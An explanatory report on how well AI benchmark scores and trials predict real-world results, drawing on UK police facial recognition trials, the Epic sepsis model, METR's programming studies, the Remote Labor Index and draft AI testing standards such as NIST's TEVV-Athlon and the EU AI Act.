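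At the software's default threshold of 0.60, and with adjusted settings for detecting faces, the hit rate was 89 per cent and the estimated false-alert rate for a list of 10,000 was about one in 6,000.

Testing on the street also revealed problems that a test on stored portraits would have missed. In Cardiff the temperature reached 33 °C and the cameras failed. The replacement camera recorded smaller faces at worse angles, and the hit rate dropped until the researchers changed the settings and ran the video again. Police officers at a live deployment would not have had a second chance to scan the same people. On the busiest day, the software recognised 91 per cent of passes by volunteers taller than 170 cm but only 77 per cent of passes by shorter ones, probably because the crowd blocked the camera's view of them.

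*Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (Science & Technology in Policing, 2023), a study published by British police, was only partly operational. The cameras, streets and crowds were real, but no police officer judged the alerts, and the volunteers were told not to look down at their phones as they approached the cameras. Their watchlist photographs were also new, whereas a police photograph may be years old. Same-day photographs were the easiest category in the Feret tests of the 1990s, so the hit rate for wanted people is probably below 89 per cent.

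Mansfield followed parts 1 and 2 of the biometric standard, not the part on operational evaluation. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) reused the 2022 street recordings as a benchmark to test a rival product, and called the work a "technology evaluation".

### The dispute over what the trials showed

The Met had held ten trials by early 2019 and commissioned two researchers at the University of Essex to study them. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) covered the last six. The software produced 42 matches, and the researchers were absolutely confident that eight were right, according to Computer Weekly. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) described the system as "81 per cent inaccurate", and the Met attacked the researchers' findings.

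The 81 per cent figure counts all 34 remaining matches as wrong. But an unconfirmed match may be correct, and the researchers also found the criteria for the watchlists unclear, so the number of false alerts could have been lower than 34.

The figure also measures something different from the false-alert rate. For earlier versions of the software, Mansfield gives a hit rate of about 72 per cent and a false-alert rate of about one in 1,000, averaged over four deployments. If 34,000 people walk past a system with that false-alert rate, it will produce about 34 false alerts. If it also produces eight correct alerts, 81 per cent of its alerts will be wrong, even though 99.9 per cent of the people passed without a false alert. The false-alert rate is useful to a passer-by who wants to know how likely the police are to stop her by mistake, but an officer who is about to stop her needs to know how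 often alerts are right.

As with the bank's fraud tool, the share of alerts that are correct depends on how common the targets are. If one wanted person passes on the imaginary day instead of ten, the share at a threshold of 0.60 falls from 67 to 17 per cent. A police force can therefore improve this figure by choosing locations where wanted people are more common, and critics can't infer from a low figure alone that the software is bad.

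Arrests do not settle the question either. The Met told Parliament that its trials had correctly identified ten people and led to eight arrests, according to an answer reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament. But a correct alert need not end in an arrest. In *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (The Star, 2026), a reporter describes watching officers stop a man after an alert in May 2026, question him and let him go. The police later said that the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant. To show that the technology helped, the police would also need to compare the results with those from similar days or places without the cameras.

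The 2022 study started another dispute, about bias. Big Brother Watch (2023), a campaign group, said the study confirmed significant race and sex biases. According to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*, Mansfield told MPs that bias against Black people appeared at low thresholds, which he believed the police did not use.

False alerts clearly differed by ethnicity at the lowest threshold, 0.56. The software produced them for 33 volunteers, 22 of whom were Black, although Black volunteers made only 29 per cent of the passes. At 0.60, with the adjusted settings, it produced false alerts for seven volunteers, four of them Asian, three Black and none White. Mansfield found no statistically significant imbalance at that threshold. But White volunteers made 45 per cent of the passes, and if ethnicity made no difference, the chance that none of the seven would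 be White is about 1.5 per cent. This is somewhat weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because the calculation tests a pattern noticed after the event, but the pattern fits the results at the lower thresholds.

This is harder to settle because Mansfield counted a system as equitable if differences between groups were not statistically significant. A smaller study is therefore more likely to find a system equitable, because it can detect only large differences. The evidence supports using a threshold of 0.60 or higher, as Mansfield recommends, since false alerts become rare for everyone, but it does not show that the remaining false alerts fall equally on all groups.

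### Other places, other days and new versions

An operational result applies to the conditions in which testers obtained it. The hit rate in Mansfield's study was 94 per cent in Cardiff and between 83 and 91 per cent on the three days in Oxford Street. The Oxford Street rate varied by 8 percentage points within ten days, with the same software. All five deployments took place in bright sunshine, so they provide little evidence of how the system performs in rain or on a winter evening. A police force in another city can use the study to decide what to check, but it has to measure its own hit rate.

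Evaluators cannot restage those days to compare two products, but they can run a new version on saved video of the same crowd. They still need to choose the threshold again. For the rival product, Science & Technology in Policing's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* gives thresholds of 50, 55 and 63, which are on a different scale from Neoface's. An update to a familiar product could also change what a score of 0.60 means. Evaluators also cannot use old video to test how a new version works with new cameras.

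### Rare failures and the rule of three

Even in stable conditions, a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that would produce such a clean run only 5 per cent of the time:

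(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 failure-free trials, the failure rate could still be about 1 per cent. To show that it is below one in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 failure-free trials. If one failure occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the evaluator needs about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

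The facial recognition study shows how much an error limit depends on whether the trials are independent. At a threshold of 0.64, the software gave no false alerts in about 4,000 passes. By the rule of three, the false-alert rate is below 0.075 per cent for the full watchlist, or about one in 24,000 for a list of 10,000, which agrees with Mansfield's published limit. But the passes came from only 405 people, about ten passes each, and someone who resembles a person on the list may cause an alert every time. At a threshold of 0.62, one volunteer caused both false alerts. If each volunteer counts as one trial, the upper limit for the list of 10,000 rises tenfold, to about one person in 2,400.

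Updates make it harder to collect enough trials. A shop that handles 1,000 refund requests a day needs 30 days without a wrong payment to show that such payments happen less than once in 10,000 requests. If its supplier replaces the model every three weeks, the shop will have only 21,000 requests for each version. Results from the old version are still useful if the new one behaves similarly, but the shop would have to test that too. It can ask the supplier to keep each version available for longer, or rerun its recorded requests on each new version before letting that version make payments.

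## How well benchmark scores predict results in use

Operational tests can take months, and the developer may replace the model before they finish. Buyers could skip much of this testing if benchmark scores predicted results in use well. Researchers can check this only where they have both a benchmark score and a result in use for the same system, or at least for similar ones. The most useful evidence comes from medicine, programming and freelance work.

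### Medicine

In a randomised study led from the University of Oxford, members of the public read descriptions of medical cases and had to decide what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used a language model, while a control group used whatever sources they liked. The models did well when tested on the cases without users. People who used the same models did much worse, and no better than the control group. These users often left out details the model needed or failed to pick the right suggestion out of several.

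A health service that chose a public chatbot by how well the model did alone would have badly overestimated how well it would work with the public. However, the study used models from 2024, and the participants were imagining symptoms they didn't have. Current models may be better at asking for missing details, so the gap between how well models do alone and with users may have narrowed.

An older case is the first Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model is a statistical formula, not a language model. Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in an outside validation in 2021 it missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18 per cent of patients, according to *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and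 Bhardwaj, 2026).

Other outside tests gave very different results. They used the AUC, the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version. One possible reason for the poor results is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model could get credit for predicting something the doctors had already noticed.

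In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

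| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic had reported AUCs between 0.83 and 0.86 from its own tests, so this time the maker's figures predicted the AUC elsewhere fairly well. The new version also beat the old one at every site. But a hospital could not have worked out from the AUC how many false alarms its nurses would face. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, yet a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth. In Michigan, the model would have flagged about 800 visits with sepsis and about 5,300 without it over four months. A hospital also can't copy another hospital's threshold, since a score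 of 14 in Michigan corresponded to a score of 37 at Emory.

The 60 per cent figure is a high estimate because the researchers, following Epic's advice, left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count yet. In Michigan these patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught 42 per cent. The study measured how accurate the warnings were, not whether they saved lives. Correct warnings came before doctors first tested for or treated sepsis, by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours depending on the site, so they could have been useful.

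### Whether AI speeds up programmers

In early 2025 the best models could complete 40 to 52 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. Between February and June that year METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, ran a randomised trial of whether AI helped professional programmers. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), although the developers had expected it to save time.

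The trial does not show that the benchmark scores were wrong. SWE-bench Verified tests a model working alone on small repairs. The developers in the trial knew their code well, and they had to explain each task to the AI and check its output. A model that gets half of all small repairs right may not help a developer who can do them quickly and has to check which ones it got right.

METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18 per cent less time, but the interval runs from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

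Neither result rules out an AI that makes no difference. METR believes that the true saving was larger, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants also held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided any issue that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. (METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which can't have helped.) The effect of the missing tasks is easy to work out:

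true saving = (1 − h) × m + h × w

Here h is the share of the work that developers held back, measured in hours without AI, m is the saving on the tasks they submitted, and w is the saving on the tasks they held back. If m is 4 per cent, h is 10 per cent and w is 90 per cent, the true saving is about 13 per cent. Nobody knows h or w, so this calculation can't correct METR's estimate, but a few missing tasks could have hidden most of the benefit.

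The measured times also had problems. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* concludes that newer models speed developers up materially. This is probably right, but it depends more on what developers told METR than on the times METR measured in its trial. METR calls the trial very weak evidence for the size of the change.

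### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

In another study, METR kept the benchmark's problems and the models' solutions and changed only how the solutions were graded. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written repairs to three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, 265 of which had passed the automated tests. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 (both 2025). The maintainers did not know who or what had written each repair.

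Reviewers' judgments differ, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 repairs written by people that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. The adjusted rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7. At this average gap, a model that scored 60 per cent on the benchmark would have an acceptance rate of about 36 per cent, or about 25 per cent without the adjustment.

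Many of the rejected repairs worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke something else or didn't fix the problem.

METR's main caveat is that the models had one attempt each, whereas a person can revise code after a reviewer comments on it. A model probably could too. The gap therefore shows how wrong a buyer would be to read a 60 per cent score as "60 per cent of its repairs are ready to use", but it doesn't show that the models were unable to write acceptable code. The study didn't cover models from 2026. METR found weak signs that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but these disappeared when it looked only at the leading model of each period.

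Cognition, which sells the programming agent Devin, has tried to build the maintainers' judgment into a benchmark. Its *Introducing FrontierCode* explains that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spent over 40 hours on each, and set the criteria for a change they would accept. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the current version, which has larger tasks and stricter criteria. A solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero, and other solutions get a weighted score based on the criteria they meet.

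Some criteria cover things the instructions leave out. If the instructions report a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, a thorough agent should fix both. By contrast, the instructions for one Terminal-Bench 4.0 task specify which inputs the program must handle, which features it can omit and how fast it has to be, which is more detail than a colleague usually gets.

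Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports the best score so far, 49.1 per cent, by Claude Fable 5.2. This is an average mark, not the share of solutions that a project would accept. No solution can score more than 100 per cent, so at least 49.1 per cent of Fable's solutions must have passed every blocking criterion, but fewer may have met all the other criteria.

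Cognition tested eight other models on both the new version and the previous one.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
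| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The eight models rank similarly on both versions, with 24 of the 28 pairs keeping their order (Kendall's τ = 0.71). But the gap between the best and worst models grew from 11 points to 28. A buyer who saw only the older scores might have picked SWE-2 over Claude Opus 5.5 to save money, since it was less than 5 points behind. On harder work, it was more than 21 points behind.

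Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third place to sixth, but the scores don't suggest that Cognition had tuned it for the older version. Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, according to *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). SWE-2 leads Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one, so the gain from that training carried over. Both models do worse than their rivals on harder tasks.

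FrontierCode's results do not yet show whether maintainers would accept high-scoring code. Maintainers wrote the criteria in advance and software applies them, so each score is a prediction of what a maintainer would decide. Cognition also competes with the companies it ranks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside page on the earlier version, labels it "Not enough info".

### The Remote Labor Index

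Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, built a benchmark from projects that freelancers had already been paid for. They bought these projects, which included architectural drawings, animations, games and data analysis, and kept 240 after checking them. Most came from the freelance website Upwork. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

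An AI agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three trained judges, working independently, have up to 20 minutes to compare it with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. The majority decides. The researchers had tried detailed marking schemes but found that work could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

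In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects, or about six of the 240. Some of the failures were crude, such as an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 per cent for that model at high effort, or about 99 projects. The other three models with a score in the same table got between 17.9 and 21.3 per cent.

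With 240 projects, the margin of error on 41.3 per cent is about 6 points either way, so chance cannot explain the rise. Mazeika and colleagues reported that judges agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, but nearly all the work was failing then. Two judges who each accepted a random 2.5 per cent of the work would still agree 95 per cent of the time. If they each accepted a random 41 per cent, they would agree only about half the time. Agreement among judges is therefore much more informative now than in 2025, and the researchers expected it to fall as the AI's work grew more complex.

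The percentage also gives small and large projects equal weight. Manus completed 2.5 per cent of the projects, but they were worth only $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2 per cent. Fable's share of the total value may also differ from the 41.3 per cent of projects it completed.

In 2025 the index was good evidence that high scores on exams and puzzles greatly overstated what AI could do for a client. The rise to 41.3 per cent is strong evidence against the further conclusion, which some people drew, that progress on benchmarks does not carry over to real work. Later models did better on academic tests and also completed far more of the paid projects. The older scores were a better guide to the direction of later progress than to what a model could do at the time.

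The index is still a benchmark, so the work doesn't have to satisfy a client. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out jobs that involve talking to a client or working in a team. In use, someone also has to write the brief and check the work to find the 59 per cent of projects that fail. If checking a $200 job takes an expert an hour, the expert's pay for that hour reduces the saving.

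Other tests of office work do not predict the index precisely either. On AA-Briefcase, another model in Anthropic's table had a slightly higher rating than Fable 5.2 (1800 against 1785), but it completed only 21.3 per cent of the freelance projects. Anthropic does not mark that result as a high-effort run, so the settings may explain part of the difference.

### How common such failures are

Mondal and Bhardwaj argue that the gap between benchmarks and usefulness is systematic. They collected cases from education, software, healthcare and law, and describe three types of failure:

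- Proxy displacement is the use of a convenient measure in place of the thing that matters. About 40 per cent of the programs that GitHub's Copilot wrote in one study had a known type of security flaw, which tests of whether code works don't detect.
- Temporal collapse is treating a short-term result as a lasting one. Studies of a mental-health chatbot found improvement after two or three weeks, but the evidence for longer periods is weak.
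- Distributional concealment is an average that hides a failure for some group. An algorithm for choosing patients for extra care used past costs as a stand-in for illness. Black patients with the same score as White patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses.

The types are a useful checklist for anyone planning a test, but the collection is weak evidence of how often benchmarks mislead. Mondal and Bhardwaj do not explain how they looked for cases, and they include only cases where they see a gap. Twenty-eight failures would be a failure rate of 70% among 40 systems with high scores, but only 0.7% among 4,000.

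The cases are also uneven. The paper gives their number as 28 in the abstract, 25 in the text and 24 in the table's heading, though the table lists 28. It is about generative AI, but at least ten cases concern other systems, such as heart monitors and tenant-screening scores. Some show no failure. For example, the entry on tutoring software says that researchers seldom measured whether pupils could apply what they had learned to other contexts, and the claim that AI summaries "plausibly" harm learning is an inference from older memory research. The text describes the Epic Sepsis Model as a serious failure, but the table describes it as having performed reasonably well.

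The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or how risky a system will be. This allows for predictions that are too low as well as too high, which fits the evidence better than considering only the systems that disappointed.

### Scores that are too low

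Some tests fail work that people could use, so a system can be useful without a good benchmark score. Mondal and Bhardwaj say that a good score is not sufficient for usefulness, but they go too far in calling it necessary.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found over-strict tests, which reject valid repairs, in about a tenth of the benchmark's problems. METR's maintainers reviewed repairs that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found a valid repair for only one problem. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding because, with so few problems reviewed, the true share of problems with wrongly rejected repairs could still be as high as one in six.

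A benchmark can also hold AI to a higher standard than people have to meet. In 80 per cent of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project accepted, often because reviewers found faults in the original. Some solutions that score zero might therefore have been good enough for the project. METR's maintainers turned down a third of the human repairs, so human programmers would have looked unreliable too if METR had not adjusted for this.

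Most tests also allow no second attempt. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, 17.6 per cent of the AI's deliveries had problems such as corrupt, empty or unusable files. A real client would have asked for a working file. Some of those projects would still have failed because the work was also poor, but a fair comparison with freelancers would allow the revisions that clients routinely request.

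### Separating the causes of a gap

A benchmark score can differ from the result in use because the tasks, the users, the surrounding software or the standard of quality differ, or because time has passed. Each cause has a different remedy, so it helps to know which one matters most. An evaluator can find out by starting from the benchmark and changing one condition at a time. The table illustrates this for the refund assistant, using invented figures.

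| Condition that the shop changes | Cause | Success rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original benchmark) | | 90% | |
| Its own past requests replace the benchmark's | Tasks | 84% | −6 |
| Its own order software replaces the imitation | Integration | 74% | −10 |
| People replace the simulated customers | Users | 68% | −6 |
| A senior clerk marks the results | Quality standards | 60% | −8 |
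| The shop repeats the test six months later | Elapsed time | 63% | +3 |

Here the largest loss comes from the shop's own software, so a better connection to the order system would probably help more than a model with a higher benchmark score. However, the figures depend on the sequence in which the changes are made. Vague customers may do little harm while the software is simple and a great deal once the assistant has to search for the right order, so a shop that brought in people before its own software would attribute less of the loss to them.

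Several of the studies come close to changing only one condition. In METR's study, maintainers graded the same repairs that the automated tests had graded, which isolates the standard of quality. The Oxford study changed the user but kept the cases and models the same. For integration, Mazeika and colleagues ran GPT-5 on the freelance projects with two sets of tools. It completed 1.7 per cent of the projects (four) by typing commands and 0.8 per cent (two) by operating a computer screen. Those are far too few to show which tools are better, but the comparison illustrates how to isolate integration.

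A model's score can drop sharply when the tasks change. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, an older test that is nearly saturated, SWE-2 scored 92.8 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 91.4, so the two models looked about equal. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4, SWE-2 scored 27.3 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8.

The effect of AI on people's work can improve or worsen over time. METR's original developers were slower with AI in early 2025, and the ten who returned later that year were probably faster, as both the tools and the developers' habits had changed. But people who rely on AI may lose skills they need when it fails, and a test on the first day cannot detect that. To measure this loss, the shop could have its clerks settle a sample of disputes without the assistant before they start using it and again six months later. It would also need a control group of clerks who never had the assistant.

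## What a testing standard needs to cover

A testing standard lets a buyer and a supplier agree in advance on what a test must include. Without one, the buyer has to work out afterwards what a quoted figure means. Several organisations have written parts of a standard for AI, but most of these documents are drafts or voluntary, and none requires all the evidence that a buyer like the refund shop needs.

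### The documents that exist

In 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, which applies their established software-testing series, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI systems. It is a technical specification, which organisations can use now but which has less standing than a full international standard. ISO and IEC's work on graded benchmarking, TR 42106, is a technical report, which informs readers and sets no requirements.

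NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025) outlines a broader standard. NIST plans to give the finished draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in the ISO/IEC group on AI. If that group adopts the project, NIST will have no more influence over the result than any other contributor. In *AI Standards Zero Drafts* (2026), Dunietz, who leads NIST's AI standards group, reported that NIST was still turning the outline and public comments into a draft.

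NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026) gives organisations a method for building their own assessments. The OCC (2026), a US bank regulator, has written a framework that its examiners can use to judge how a bank uses AI in lending, payments, fraud detection and customer service. The European Union's AI Act is the only law in the table.

| Document | Status | Binding? | What it covers | Requires a use case? | Requires operational evidence? | Requires retesting? |
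|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Published 2025 | No | AI systems and their parts | Testers start from the system's risks | No set trial | Regression tests after changes |
| ISO/IEC TR 42106 | Technical report | No | Qualities of AI systems | No | No | No |
| NIST's TEVV outline | Outline; draft in progress | No | Any AI system | For validation | No | Plans "may need" it |
| TEVV-Athlon | Draft; comments closed 6 October 2026 | No | Any AI system | Starts from the organisation's objectives | Recommends real-world testing | As needed |
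| OCC framework | Issued 2026 | Guides bank examiners | A bank's use of AI | Covers purpose and permitted use | Covers performance monitoring | Through monitoring |
| EU AI Act | In force since 2024; duties start in stages | Yes | High-risk systems and general-purpose models | Yes, for high-risk systems | Monitoring after sale; trials before sale are optional | After a substantial modification |

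Under the EU AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must test it before sale, using metrics and thresholds that the supplier set beforehand and that suit the system's intended purpose. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The Act requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but doesn't require suppliers to use a particular one. Suppliers of some high-risk systems may also run a trial in real conditions before sale. They need the national authority's approval and normally the participants' informed consent. The trial can normally last up to six months.

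These duties depend on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes judging whether people are creditworthy but expressly excludes detecting financial fraud, and it doesn't include handling refunds. A bank could therefore deploy a fraud tool without breaking the Act's testing rules even if nearly all the tool's alarms were false.

Most of the Act's duties on high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, partly because the European standards that would explain how to comply were late. A supplier should check the current text of the Act before relying on any of these dates. Duties on developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and for the most powerful models they include adversarial testing.

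American guidance is changing too. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) announced a draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which succeeds its AI Risk Management Framework 1.0. TEVV-Athlon responds to the older framework's call for a testing methodology, so NIST may have to revise TEVV-Athlon to fit the new one. The White House finalised a separate voluntary framework for testing leading models in August, but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Until it is published, buyers can't use it to judge a supplier's tests.

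### How TEVV-Athlon works

The name TEVV-Athlon plays on contests such as the triathlon, in which no single event decides the result. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists its four stages. Applied to the refund assistant, they might go like this:

1. Articulate and organise. The shop writes down what it needs to know, such as whether the assistant can handle refunds under $200 without making more wrong payments than the clerks do.
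2. Define and construct. The shop decides what to measure and builds the tests.
3. Apply and measure. The shop runs the tests and collects the data.
4. Synthesise and interrogate. The shop works out what the results mean for its decision and looks for reasons to doubt them.

The tests consist of Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks. Blocks are the domains the organisation wants to measure, according to UMBC's *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework* (2026). For the refund assistant, the Blocks could be correct payments, correct handovers to a clerk, and customer satisfaction. The Events could be a replay of old requests, a session with recruits acting as customers, and a month in which the assistant runs alongside the clerks. The Tools could be a program that compares payments with the policy, a marking sheet, and a questionnaire. The table gives invented results.

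| Block | Replay of old requests | Recruits as customers | A month alongside clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct payments | 94% | 88% | 86% |
| Correct handovers | 90% | 71% | 74% |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | No data | 3.9 | No data |

The average for correct payments is 89 per cent, but that isn't the assistant's accuracy in any situation it will face. In the last stage, the shop should instead find out why the assistant did so much better in the replay. Clerks may have added missing order numbers to the old records, which made those requests easier than new ones. If so, the shop could have the assistant ask for an order number at the start, then repeat the test with live requests.

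The empty cells are also useful. While the assistant runs alongside the clerks, customers still deal only with a clerk, so this Event can't show whether they like the assistant. The shop would have missed this if it had listed only its tests and not what each one measures.

According to Marks, the draft includes Goodhart's law, that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it a target. NIST therefore recommends several complementary kinds of test. A supplier can tune a product for one Event more easily than for a replay, a session with recruits and a month of live requests at once.

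Marks, a consultant on technology risk, welcomes the fact that there is no standard list of tests. He suggests that managers ask what the organisation wanted to learn, why it chose its measures, what assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what it did not test. Buyers should ask any supplier the same questions, as well as who ran the tests, on which version, and what result would have counted as a failure.

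The method's freedom in choosing tests works well for a shop that tests an assistant for its own use, since easy tests would mislead only the shop itself. But a supplier has a reason to choose easy tests. It could leave out the recruits, report the 94 per cent from the replay, and truthfully say that it had followed the framework. A full standard therefore needs minimum requirements that suppliers can't opt out of.

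### The use, its limits and the version

The tester should first state what the system will be used for and the limits of that use. Otherwise, a buyer may treat a result for small refunds requested by chat as evidence of how the system handles furniture disputes by telephone. NIST's worksheet for describing use cases and the "intended purpose" in the EU AI Act already supply most of this statement. The OCC framework begins with "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use". Permitted use matters because people often use a system for more than its owner planned. If the shop doesn't permit the assistant to discuss legal claims, the tester should check that it declines to.

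The tester also has to say which parts of the system the claim covers. NIST gives the example of an organisation that wants to know whether a system is secure but tests only the model. A good result would not show whether an attacker could get in through the servers or other infrastructure.

The report should then identify the exact version tested. ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, already requires laboratories to identify the tested item unambiguously. This is easy for a steel bolt, but the refund assistant has five parts: a model, instructions, a search tool, a returns policy and payment rules. If each part changes every two months and the changes fall on different days, the shop has a new system about every 12 days. A report that gives only the model's name could apply to dozens of different systems within two years.

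NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) offers a template for describing datasets and models. The template would help the shop describe the model, but the shop would have to record its own instructions, tools and settings. The shop should also save a copy of the whole configuration so that someone can later run the same tests on the same system.

### Measures that fit the purpose

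The tester should give evidence that each measure tracks what the buyer cares about. Suppose a supplier counts a refund request as resolved if the customer doesn't write again within a week. That count will include customers who gave up as well as those who received the right refund, so an assistant could score better by exhausting people's patience.

To check the measure, the tester can have a senior clerk read a sample of 200 conversations without seeing how the software scored them, then compare the two sets of marks. If the clerk judges that 30 of the 160 cases the software marked "resolved" went wrong, then nearly one in five of the supplier's successes is false. AI 800-2 and the checklist by Bean and colleagues both cover validity for benchmarks, and the same check works for measures in an operational trial.

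More detailed measures aren't always better. In NIST's example, an evaluator could measure user satisfaction by counting things that software can track, such as waiting time and number of messages, or by surveying users. The counts are easier to repeat, but they may miss why people were unhappy. NIST also expects that some heavily debated goals, including some about ethical behaviour, may never be fully testable. A standard should let the tester write "not measured" in such cases, because requiring a number for every goal would encourage people to invent one.

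### Samples and pass marks

The report should state which population the test cases came from, how the tester chose them and how uncertain the result is. AI 800-2 and AI 800-3 supply much of this for benchmarks. Operational tests have a further problem, which is that many of the cases may come from the same people. A useful approximation is:

effective sample size = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of requests, m is the number from each customer, and ρ measures how similar one customer's results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If 100 customers make ten requests each and ρ is 0.3, the 1,000 requests carry as much information as 270 independent ones. At a success rate of 90 per cent, the margin of error is about 3.6 percentage points either way instead of 1.9. A weak test could easily meet a standard that sets a minimum number of requests but not of customers.

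The buyer should also set the pass mark before the test. Suppose the shop will accept an assistant that settles at least 180 of 200 test requests correctly, or 90 per cent. An assistant with a true success rate of 88 per cent will pass nearly one time in four by luck. If the supplier is allowed up to five attempts, each with new requests, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 72 per cent, even if the changes it makes between attempts leave the true success rate at 88 per cent. The standard therefore has to limit the number of attempts, or at least require the supplier to report them all.

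A stricter rule would require 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is above 90 per cent, so the assistant would need 188 correct results out of 200. An assistant with a true rate of 88 per cent would almost never pass, but one with a true rate of 95 per cent would fail about one time in five, which hurts the supplier and a shop that could have used it. A larger sample reduces both kinds of mistake.

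ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories that declare a pass or fail to document their decision rule, taking into account the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting an item. The EU AI Act also requires thresholds set in advance for high-risk systems, and IMDA's starter kit recommends them. None of these documents specifies where the shop should set the threshold. The clerks' error rate would be a sensible starting point.

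### Tests with users and a trial in service

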